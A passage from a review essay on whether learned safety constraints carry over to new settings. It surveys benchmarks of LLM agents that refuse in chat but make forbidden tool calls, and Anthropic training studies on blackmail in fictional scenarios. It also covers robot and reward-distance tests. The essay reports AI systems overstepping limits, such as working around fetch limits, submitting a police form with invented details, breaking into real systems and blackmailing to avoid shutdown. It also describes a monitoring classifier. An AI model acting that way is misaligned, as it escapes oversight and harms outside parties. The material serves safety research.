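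| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 21 | 49 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 7 | 23 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 19 | 58 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 14 | 53 |

When a model did call a tool under the neutral prompt, it avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's lead comes mostly from avoiding tools rather than from better judgement about them. That may be too harsh, because in four of the six workplaces any call to a tool that reads data counted as forbidden, so making no call was often the right response. The legitimate requests could in principle separate restraint from a general reluctance to use tools. But the main figure for them, that 3.8% led to a forbidden call, doesn't measure how often a model failed to do a job it should have done.

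Cartagena and Teixeira suggest that writing text and choosing tool calls are partly separate processes, and that safety training has mostly shaped the first. They cite runs in which GPT-5.2 redacted personal data in its reply but put the real values into its tool calls. A model that had learned "do not display personal data" rather than "do not disclose it" would behave this way. A model that was only filling in the arguments the tool needed might also do so.

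Claude's failures look different: in 222 of its 254 unsafe runs without blocking, a keyword classifier found that the model had acknowledged the risk before going ahead. In one run with blocking, Claude identified the request as attempted manipulation, resolved not to bypass any security, and then asked for four production passwords and keys, reasoning that it could "let the access controls handle" the question of permission. The blocking program stopped those calls, which would otherwise have gone through. The classifier's categories are rough, but in this run Claude clearly recognised the norm and still did not apply it to its own calls.

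### The same request with and without tools

Cartagena and Teixeira always gave the models tools, so their results don't show what each model would have done with the same request in chat. *Behavior Beyond Text*, from October 2026, makes that comparison. Its 2,304 prompts come in matched groups of three: one without tools, one with tools and ordinary wording, and one with tools and added pressure. Half of the groups are harmful requests, which gives 384 comparisons per model. The requests concern finance, healthcare, education and law, with five tools for each field.

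The researchers defined one forbidden action for each of the 20 tools and wrote a fixed rule to detect it. A rule might check whether a call asked for protected health information or left a required approval field empty. The rules also flagged 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs with tools, depending on the model.

Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat for which the matched run with tools contained a forbidden call:

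divergence = (refused in chat and unsafe with tools) / (refused in chat)

With ordinary wording, this rate ranged from 10% to 52%. Since the denominator includes only requests the model refused in chat, a model can't improve its score by refusing more or less often there. The last column below follows from the paper's other rates and covers the requests the model did not refuse in chat.

| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if refused in chat | Unsafe call with tools, if not refused in chat |
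|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat therefore helps somewhat in predicting what the model will do with tools. Llama is half as likely to make an unsafe call when it has refused in chat, but Qwen is only about a sixth less likely. Command R's low rates are partly due to how rarely it used tools. It made a call in response to only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

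Safety instructions in the system prompt lowered the divergence for every model, but by very different amounts. It fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama, from 63% to 39% for Qwen, and only from 25% to 23% for Mistral.

The matched requests differed in wording as well as in tools. The chat versions did not mention tools, while the others asked the model to use particular ones, which may itself encourage the model more strongly to act. The paper acknowledges that it cannot attribute the remaining failures to the tools themselves, although elsewhere it describes the failure as intrinsic to the tool setting. Cartagena and Teixeira's results reduce this concern somewhat, since naming the tool made no significant difference to five of their six models, though it made GPT-5.2 less safe by about 10 percentage points.

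Some of the chat refusals that disappeared once the models had tools may never have expressed a norm. When one prompt asked for a student's full academic history to be sent to a personal email address, Llama answered, "I can't fulfill that request." It had no tools, so this was true regardless of what it had learned about privacy. Scobee and Sastry's car raises the same difficulty, because an observer cannot tell which of its limits come from the law and which from the engine.

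In other cases the model stated the norm and broke it in the same reply. When asked to pull a patient's record quietly, without an access request, Gemma wrote that doing so would violate the patient's privacy. It asked for the patient's ID, but the same reply contained a call for the full record under the ID 12345, which nobody had given it. In another reply, Gemma wrote that it had only simulated a call to search privileged legal files and would not execute it, but the software had recorded a real call. A sample call in a chat window is only an illustration, but the same text becomes an action if software executes every well-formed call. The move from text to tools then changes the dynamics as well as the list of available actions.

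### A refusal signal that weakens

*Behavior Beyond Text* also looks for a cause inside the models. As a language model processes a prompt, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, or vector. The researchers recorded this vector at the point where the model was about to answer, for harmful and harmless chat prompts, and subtracted one average from the other:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

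The result, r, is a direction in vector space. The paper measures how far a prompt's vector extends along r and calls this number the prompt's refusal activation.

This number was lower with tools than without them in four of the five models, all except Llama. In every model, a lower value also predicted an unsafe call. In a random pair of one unsafe run and one safe run, the unsafe run has the lower value 76% to 86% of the time.

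To test whether the drop causes unsafe calls, the researchers reset the number in runs with tools to its value for the matched chat prompt. This eliminated only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models, which suggests that the drop is not the whole explanation. It eliminated 90% in Gemma, but Gemma had made only about 40 unsafe calls to begin with. When an unsafe call disappeared, the model usually made no call at all. At most 9% of any model's unsafe calls turned into safe ones, and at least 80% of the calls that the models still made were unsafe.

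The signal thus seems to affect whether a model acts more than how it acts. In Qwen, strengthening the signal further with a push along r cut the share of harmful requests that led to unsafe calls from 54% to 24%, but it also cut tool use on harmless requests from 66% to 48%. In Mistral, a small push cut unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. No setting removed nearly all the unsafe calls without severely over-restricting the model or garbling its output.

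The direction r may not represent refusal. Removing it made three of the models refuse less in chat, but Qwen refused more, and so did Gemma when the researchers removed a corrected version of r. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves the model's answers to harmless prompts largely unchanged. The prompts with tools were also worded differently, which may have caused part of the drop. Llama's results need particular caution, because its rate of unsafe calls was 29% in the main comparison but 61% in the resetting test.

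All five models have openly available weights and date from 2024 or 2025, and the largest has 70 billion parameters. The setup had no planning or memory and did not execute the calls. An agent that sees the result of its first call might correct itself or do more damage with the second.

### Teaching by example and teaching by reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that safety training in chat can make an agent much safer when it uses tools, depending on what the chats contain. If text and tool calls were separate processes, this training would have little effect on the agent.

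Earlier tests at Anthropic, where Kutasov and colleagues work, had shown that Claude 4 models would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. Nearly all of the safety training for those models had consisted of chats without tools. Kutasov and colleagues now think the lack of tool use in that training was largely responsible for the behavior, and that in unfamiliar situations the models relied on what they had learned from ordinary text, including stories about misbehaving AI.

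Researchers trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and tested each one in three fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The most obvious training data consisted of about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the assistant behaved well. For a second dataset, they added instructions about ethics while Claude was generating the responses, then deleted those instructions before training. These responses more often discussed why the harmful option was wrong, whereas those in the first dataset often just ignored that option. A third dataset contained only chats in which a user faced a dilemma and asked for advice, so the assistant had no tools and faced no dilemma itself.

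| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Chat advice to users with dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without its final rewrite | about 3 million | 19% |

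The advice data was the least like the test, yet it achieved the same result as the largest set of scenarios with about a twenty-eighth as much text. Something learned in chat therefore carried over to an agent with tools, which is evidence against a strict separation between chat and tool use, though a partial separation remains possible.

Constraint inference may help explain the weak result for examples alone. An assistant that ignores compromising emails in 10,000 stories might be following the norm "do not coerce people" or a narrower rule about emails, and its behaviour fits both. Explaining the reason for the behaviour rules out many of the narrower rules. Anthropic has similarly argued that demonstrations underspecify the intended generalisation. Its remedy, called model spec midtraining, is to train the model on synthetic documents that discuss what its rules are and why it has them,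 before the usual training on examples. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, this improved adherence even in situations that the training had not included.

The comparison between reasons and examples does not fully isolate the effect of the reasons. In the final rewrite of the advice, Claude revised each response to fit the constitution, the document that sets out its intended values, and this may have improved the advice itself as well as the reasons for it. Still, without the rewrite, the same kind of chat reduced harmful behaviour only from 22% to 19%, so the topic and format can't have been what mattered.

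Kutasov and colleagues also found evidence of proxies. Training on scenarios that resembled the test reduced harmful behaviour there but did not improve results on a broader assessment, where the model trained on advice did best. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. Another proxy involved the model's name. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in a scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on the character rather than the action.

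The researchers also added tool definitions and longer, more varied system prompts to training chats with harmful requests. The tools were of no use for those requests, but harmful behaviour in the test scenarios fell faster during training. The researchers call the reduction substantial in their introduction, while in the results section they describe a small but significant improvement. Because they also changed the system prompts, the experiment does not isolate the effect of the tools.

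All of this comes from one company's work on its own models. The scenarios also test whether an agent does harm on its own initiative, whereas the two studies of refusals test whether it goes along with a user's improper request. Training on reasons might also help agents refuse such requests, but Kutasov and colleagues did not test this.

### Agents on real websites

Evidence about newer models comes largely from incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report from 9 October, describes four kinds of unintended action. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, reached data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. In most of the cases, Claude met a restriction and worked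 around it instead of stopping. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), the form was a police department's tip page, which Claude filled in with invented information. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal but switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases differ from the failed refusals that the two benchmarks measured because the difficulty came up in the middle of a task, when a page required a fee or a tool reached its limit. A model in a chat window does not encounter such barriers, so chats give it little practice in stopping at them. In terms of constraint inference, the demonstrations included none of the states where this norm matters.

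That explanation is plausible, but it can't be confirmed from the report, because nobody gave the model a matched version of each task without tools, and for most of these actions no such version could exist. Rijo points out that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the rate, so readers can't tell whether the behaviour is common or varies with the model's training. The same workaround could result if Claude had learned to value finishing a task too highly, took the website for part of a test, or misjudged what its instructions allowed. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news story, comes closest to a diagnosis. It reports Anthropic as saying that alignment training is not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

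A mistaken belief about the setting is a serious possibility, because some worse incidents involved one. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The test developers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed this could have had the right norm but been mistaken about the facts, like a robot with a correct constraint and an inaccurate simulator. Such incidents appear to be rare, since Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

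The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute had enabled internet access on purpose, so a configuration error cannot explain this behaviour. The 21% rate is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the test asked the model to attack a network and ran without the safeguards that accompany Anthropic's general-release models. But the test shows that a model much newer than those in the two benchmarks can still overstep the limits of a task when it has powerful tools.

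Developers can also block a forbidden call without knowing why the model made it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, stops the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It works much like the safety filters that roboticists use. Models attempted forbidden calls about as often with Cartagena and Teixeira's blocking program as without it, but under the neutral prompt the program cut the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points. The program applied fixed rules to a handful of known tools. A classifier can cover situations that nobody listed, but because it is a trained model, it could also have learned a proxy that fails on an unfamiliar tool.

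## Tests that tell a norm from a proxy

Engineers normally test a classifier, filter or policy on held-out data, which come from the same setting as the training data but play no part in training. If a learned constraint predicts held-out demonstrations well, it must fit that setting. But a proxy fits it too, by definition, so a high score doesn't show whether the machine has learned the norm or a proxy.

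Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a constraint learned from the truck forbids only the wall or the truck's whole backward reachable tube. Both rules predict the same driving, so each new journey by the truck is equally probable under either. By Bayes' rule, recording more journeys doesn't change the odds between the two rules.

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, describe the same problem for rewards. A user prefers outcome A to B and B to C, but the agent learns to prefer A to C and C to B. While A is available, the agent chooses it and the mistake stays hidden. If A becomes unreachable after deployment, the agent chooses C, the worst outcome. They also compare two rewards on a small grid beside a cliff. When every move succeeds, both rewards have the same best route. When the agent sometimes slips, the best route under one of them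 becomes a detour, which carries a penalty of 1 but avoids the risk of a fall with a penalty of 4. This change in dynamics reveals a difference between the rewards that testing without slips would not have shown.

### Building a discriminating test

A test of a learned constraint can use the same idea:

1. Write down the norm and one rival proxy, precisely enough to predict behaviour from each.
2. Choose a change of dynamics or embodiment under which the two predictions differ.
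3. Confirm that the agent is able to comply with the norm in the target setting.
4. Run the test, and score over-restriction and missed violations separately.
5. Repeat with other changes, chosen to expose other proxies.

For the truck, the norm forbids x ≤ 0, where x is the distance to the wall. The rival constraint forbids x < v²/8, the backward reachable tube of a truck that brakes at 4 m/s².

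Testing on the car distinguishes the norm from its rival because the car brakes at 8 m/s². At 20 m/s and 40 m from the wall, it can stop with 15 m to spare, so the norm permits that state. The rival forbids it because the truck would have needed 50 m to stop. If the learned constraint is a separate function, the engineer can evaluate it at 20 m/s and 40 m.

If the constraint is implicit in a policy, the engineer has to watch the car drive. Suppose the car gets more reward for arriving sooner. If it follows the norm, it holds 20 m/s until it is 25 m away and then brakes fully. If it follows the rival, it starts to slow at 50 m and stays on the edge of the forbidden region, where v = √(8x), so it is doing 17.9 m/s at 40 m and 14.1 m/s at 25 m. The engineer should measure its speed at 25 m, where the predictions differ by almost 6 m/s, rather than at 40 m, where they differ by about 2 m/s.

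The direction of the transfer and the way the new vehicle uses the constraint both matter. The table compares a planner that predicts future states using the new vehicle's dynamics with a filter that brakes fully only when the current state is forbidden. The vehicle approaches at 20 m/s in every case.

| Transfer | Constraint used by | If the constraint is the wall | If the constraint is the old vehicle's tube |
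|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to car | Planner | Brakes at 25 m | Starts to slow at 50 m |
| Car to truck | Planner | Brakes at 50 m | Brakes at 50 m |
| Car to truck | Filter | Hits the wall at 20 m/s | Hits the wall at 14.1 m/s |
| Truck to car | Filter | Hits the wall at 20 m/s | Does not hit the wall |

Only the first row is a fair test. In the second, the planner adds the truck's own stopping distance, so the two rules again produce the same driving. The last row is misleading. The car crashes with the correct norm because nobody recomputed the filter's boundary for the car, and it stays safe with the proxy. An engineer who counted crashes there would choose the wrong rule.

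A test therefore reveals a braking margin to be a proxy when the new body is more agile than the old one in some respect. Other proxies are revealed by different changes. For example, a rule that keeps the centre of a gripper 10 cm from a glass fails on a wider gripper, even with a planner, because the planner still measures from the centre.

Before blaming the constraint for a failure, the engineer needs to know that the car could have succeeded. She can check by running a reference policy that receives the norm itself. If that policy also hits the wall, perhaps because the tyres are worn, she can learn nothing from the crash about what the learner inferred. In experiments by As and colleagues, for example, robots broke a correct, hand-written constraint because their simulator was inaccurate. She should also run a policy with no constraint. If it never hits the wall either, the task gives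 no incentive to break the norm, and a record without violations is no evidence that the learner inferred it. By comparing the policy that receives the norm with one that receives the proxy, she can estimate how large a difference to expect, and so how many runs the test needs.

To score the result, the engineer can borrow an operation that Qadri and colleagues call g. It takes any set of states to avoid and returns the tube that a particular system has around that set. If F is the failure set, Ĉ is the learned forbidden set and g uses the car's dynamics, then:

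over-restriction = states in g(Ĉ) but not in g(F)

missed violations = states in g(F) but not in g(Ĉ)

The truck's tube over-restricts the car in states between v²/16 and v²/8 from the wall, but it misses no violations.

The percentages depend on which states the engineer samples. If she draws speeds evenly from 0 to 20 m/s and distances from 0 to 60 m, the proxy wrongly forbids 16% of the states that are safe for the car. If she draws distances up to 600 m, the same proxy wrongly forbids only 1.4% of the safe states and agrees with the norm in 98.6% of all states. She should therefore sample mostly from the region where the proxy and the norm disagree, and report overall accuracy only as a secondary figure.

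Passing the test with one car rules out the truck's tube but not every proxy. Qadri and colleagues' argument about the two drivers implies that the car behaves the same whether the constraint is the wall or the car's own tube, so the learned set could still be anything between them. Testing a vehicle that brakes at 10 m/s² and stops in 20 m would narrow the range a little. Moving the wall would show whether the constraint is tied to a map coordinate instead of the wall. If the car starts to brake at 35 m, which neither rule predicts, it is probably following a proxy that nobody has described yet.

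Each repetition also needs about 300 runs without a violation to give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs end in one.

### Distances between reward functions

It is also possible to compare two rules without training or running an agent. Gleave and colleagues' method, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), does this for rewards. To remove the effects of potential shaping, it replaces each reward R with

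C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

where S, A and S′ are states and actions drawn at random. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards over a chosen collection of transitions, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

In the earlier example of the robot in the corridor, the EPIC distance depends heavily on the coverage distribution. The true reward penalised time spent in the room, while the shaped one gave 9 for every attempt to enter. Suppose the coverage distribution contains the four transitions that a working door allows, in equal proportions. Both converted rewards are then 0.45 for ending up in the corridor and −0.45 for ending up in the room, so the EPIC distance is zero. Now suppose half of the attempts to enter fail. A failed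 attempt has a converted value of 9.45 under the shaped reward but still 0.45 under the true one, and the distance rises to 0.54. EPIC can therefore detect this proxy only if someone includes transitions in the coverage distribution that never happen in the source setting.

The same condition appears in the guarantee. Gleave and colleagues prove that an agent that optimises the wrong reward loses at most

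16K · ‖R‖ · D / (1 − γ)

where D is the EPIC distance and ‖R‖ is the size of the true reward. K has to be large enough that K times the coverage probability of each transition is at least the probability that an optimal policy for either reward makes that transition. If the coverage distribution leaves out failed attempts and a policy makes some, no finite K is large enough. The bound holds for unfamiliar dynamics, then, but not for transitions that the tester left out.

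Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage to exploit this weakness. It equals the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Its distance from the true reward was 0.00005 when measured on an expert's transitions and 0.397 when measured on a mixture of expert and random behaviour. A policy trained on Mirage scored −30.4, compared with −5.2 for one trained on the true reward. This is a serious problem for safety constraints because the states that matter most are those a competent expert never visits.

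Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, object that EPIC evaluates rewards on impossible transitions, such as a home robot teleporting across a room. A learned reward's values on these transitions are close to arbitrary because it was never trained on them. In their test with a simulated arm, EPIC placed a reward learned from preferences slightly closer to the true reward than one learned by regression, although the policy from the preference reward scored 32.8 and the policy from the regression reward scored 82.3. Their measure, DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), uses a model of the dynamics to stay close to transitions that can happen, and it ranked the two rewards correctly.

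DARD gains this accuracy by assuming that the dynamics stay much the same after deployment. Wulfe and colleagues tested a reward that is equivalent to the true one on possible transitions and returns random noise on impossible ones. In a task where an agent dodges bouncing balls, its distance from the true reward was zero under DARD and about 0.64 under EPIC. Zero is correct for that environment, but if a new body made some of the impossible transitions possible, the noise would influence the agent's choices. A tester interested in transfer should therefore give DARD a model of the target environment. The learned reward may then return arbitrary values, but the agent would receive the same values there.

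STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) metrics have the strongest guarantees. In *STARC*, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) remove the effects of shaping and of redistributing reward among an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. They then rescale both rewards to a standard size and measure the distance between them. A small distance guarantees that optimising one reward instead of the other can do little harm, and a large distance guarantees that it could do a lot. Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC guarantees neither, at least by their definition of harm.

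Both guarantees apply to one environment with fixed transition probabilities. The two rewards in Skalse and Abate's grid example have a STARC distance of zero on the slippery grid but send the agent in opposite directions on a dry one. As with DARD, the tester must calculate the distance using the target's dynamics.

Missing data also makes rewards hard to compare. Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) point out in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* that a 10-by-10 grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. EPIC and DARD become unreliable when most transitions are missing from the sample, and the best STARC metrics need value functions that take a lot of computation. Their own distance, SRRD, handles sparse samples better by adding further averages to the conversion step. However, no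 adjustment of this kind can recover what a learned rule would do in transitions that only the new body can make.

For constraints, these distances also ignore differences that matter. EPIC, DARD and STARC treat a reward and any positive multiple of it as equivalent, which makes sense because both lead to the same behaviour. But a constraint also has a threshold, so multiplying its cost can change what it permits. In Yue and colleagues' example of a move that sometimes fails, the true cost was 1 and the learned cost was 0.85. If all other costs are zero, one cost function is a multiple of the other and all three distances are zero, yet the learned constraint permitted the move and the true one did not. Potential shaping causes a similar problem, because the amount it adds to every policy's total cost can push all of them across the threshold.

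If a hard constraint gives forbidden states an infinite cost, the correlation is undefined. If it gives them a cost of 1, the wall and the truck's tube are a nonzero distance apart as functions, even though the truck drives identically under both. Comparing g(Ĉ) with g(F) avoids both problems because the result depends only on which states the target can safely use.

All of these comparisons require the true reward or norm, which Gleave and colleagues acknowledge is rarely available outside benchmarks. They suggest grouping rewards learned by different techniques, since a large cluster is more likely to be correct. Such agreement would be weak evidence for constraints learned from a single truck, because every technique could recover the same tube.

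### Separating a cue from a goal

A more direct test comes from work on goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. Researchers train the agent where a cue and the goal always occur together, then separate them. In the best-known example, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents on a platform game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. The agents still dodged obstacles well, so lack of skill did not explain the failure.

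Later in 2022, Shah and colleagues at DeepMind described a proxy that looks more like excessive caution. Their agent collected apples and could pick up shields for protection against monsters. Training episodes were so short that monsters were nearly always around. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters had gone.

To test a constraint, the tester has to separate the cue from the hazard in two ways. In the example of the lion on the lower bridge, she would remove the lion to see whether the agent still avoided that bridge, which would be over-restriction. She would also put the lion on the upper bridge to see whether the agent walked into it, which would be a missed violation. Moving the coin tests only whether the agent follows the cue or the goal, so it doesn't measure either error.

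These experiments usually rearrange the agent's surroundings and leave its body unchanged. That works when the tester can move the relevant object, such as a bridge or a coin, but a braking margin is not an object. To test whether the agent is responding to the margin or to the wall, the tester has to change the brakes.

*Mind the GAP* and *Behavior Beyond Text* use the same design as the coin experiment. In chat, a model that writes a refusal also refrains from harm, but a model with tools can do one without the other.

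### Could the Point have exposed a proxy?

Anwar and colleagues' transfer from the Ant to the Point is the best-known success for learned constraints, so it matters whether the test could have failed. The Point is a very simple robot that can probably stop and turn more easily than the Ant. This agility could have hidden a missed violation, since an agile robot can avoid a boundary even with a late warning. But a tester needs an agile target to expose an oversized margin, such as one that includes the Ant's stopping distance.

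One weakness is that the Ant may have been agile enough for its tube and the failure set to be almost the same, in which case there was hardly any proxy to find. Anwar and colleagues also gave the constraint only the x and y coordinates for this transfer, so it could not represent a margin that grows with speed.

It could still have learned a fixed margin, but the Point's task was not sensitive to one. A learned boundary at x = −2 instead of −3 would have shortened the permitted part of the Point's circle by only about 5%, and a boundary at x = 0 by only 16%. Errors of this size were possible because the Ant's expert had little reason to linger near the line. Anwar and colleagues present the results as smoothed curves averaged over five seeds, in which a loss of 5% would be hard to see.

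The test did expose much larger errors, since the Point did worse with the constraints from either comparison method than with no constraint. To detect a small margin, researchers could reward the Point for standing at x = −2.9. The Point would then get no reward if the boundary were 0.2 units too strict.

### Confounds in the published tests

Several tests changed two things at once. For example, the Ant and Point tests differed in both body and task, and *Behavior Beyond Text* changed both the tools and the wording.

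A crossed design would separate the two changes. For the language models, it would test chat wording and tool wording, each with and without tools. The study ran only chat wording without tools and tool wording with tools, plus a version of the latter that applied more pressure. If models with tools made as many forbidden calls under chat wording as under tool wording, the wording could not be responsible.

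Another confound is a mismatch between what a machine learned to avoid and what the researchers counted when testing it. Tabbara and colleagues trained CrossSafe on a rough geometric model, with spheres around the robot and a box around the obstacle. These shapes can overlap when nothing has touched, but the researchers counted only physical contact. Some of the filter's over-restriction may therefore come from the training signal rather than the change of robot.

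The CrossSafe results also show why it helps to report more than collisions. The filter intervened in 13.2% of control steps on robots it had trained on and 9.2% on held-out robots. The held-out robots had more collisions but also completed more tasks, so the change of body seems to have shifted the filter's errors from over-restriction towards missed violations. The intervention rate cannot confirm this, because it includes both necessary and unnecessary interventions. Researchers could separate them by resetting the simulator to the moment of each intervention and running the planner's original action.

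The table compares the main transfer tests on the same questions. No single test changed only the body or its dynamics, used a constraint inferred from demonstrations, and also created a situation where the norm and a likely proxy clearly conflicted.

| Test | What changed | Would norm and proxy disagree? | What the researchers scored | Remaining confounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, Ant to damaged Ant | Two legs disabled | Probably not, since the new body is likely to be less agile | Reward and violations | The new agent trained in the target, so it could learn its own stopping distance |
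| Anwar and colleagues, Ant to Point | Body and task | Only slightly, unless the margin was large | Reward and violations | Two changes at once; the constraint used position only |
| Yue and colleagues, grid worlds | Rewards and reliability of moves | Yes, between a fixed penalty and a hard constraint | Reward and violations | Two changes at once; three seeds |
| Qadri and colleagues, two cars | Control limits, but no constraint moved between cars | Yes, if the agile car had used the sluggish car's constraint | Accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score | No policy trained under a transferred constraint; gaps in the demonstrations |
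| Tabbara and colleagues, held-out robots | Body | Yes, for a boundary that suits only the training robots | Collisions, completed tasks, interventions and contact force | Hand-written norm; the pretrained network may have seen the held-out robot |
| As and colleagues, simulator to hardware | Dynamics | No, because the same written constraint applied in both | Cost and reward | Tests compliance, not what a learner inferred |
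| Cartagena and Teixeira, agents with tools | System prompt; tools always present | Yes, when a refusal accompanies a forbidden call | Forbidden calls, text refusals and leaked personal data | No matched chat condition; some refusals only reported a blocked call |
| *Behavior Beyond Text*, chat to tools | Tools and wording | Yes, for requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls, and refusals and tool use on harmless requests | Two changes at once; the software did not execute the calls |
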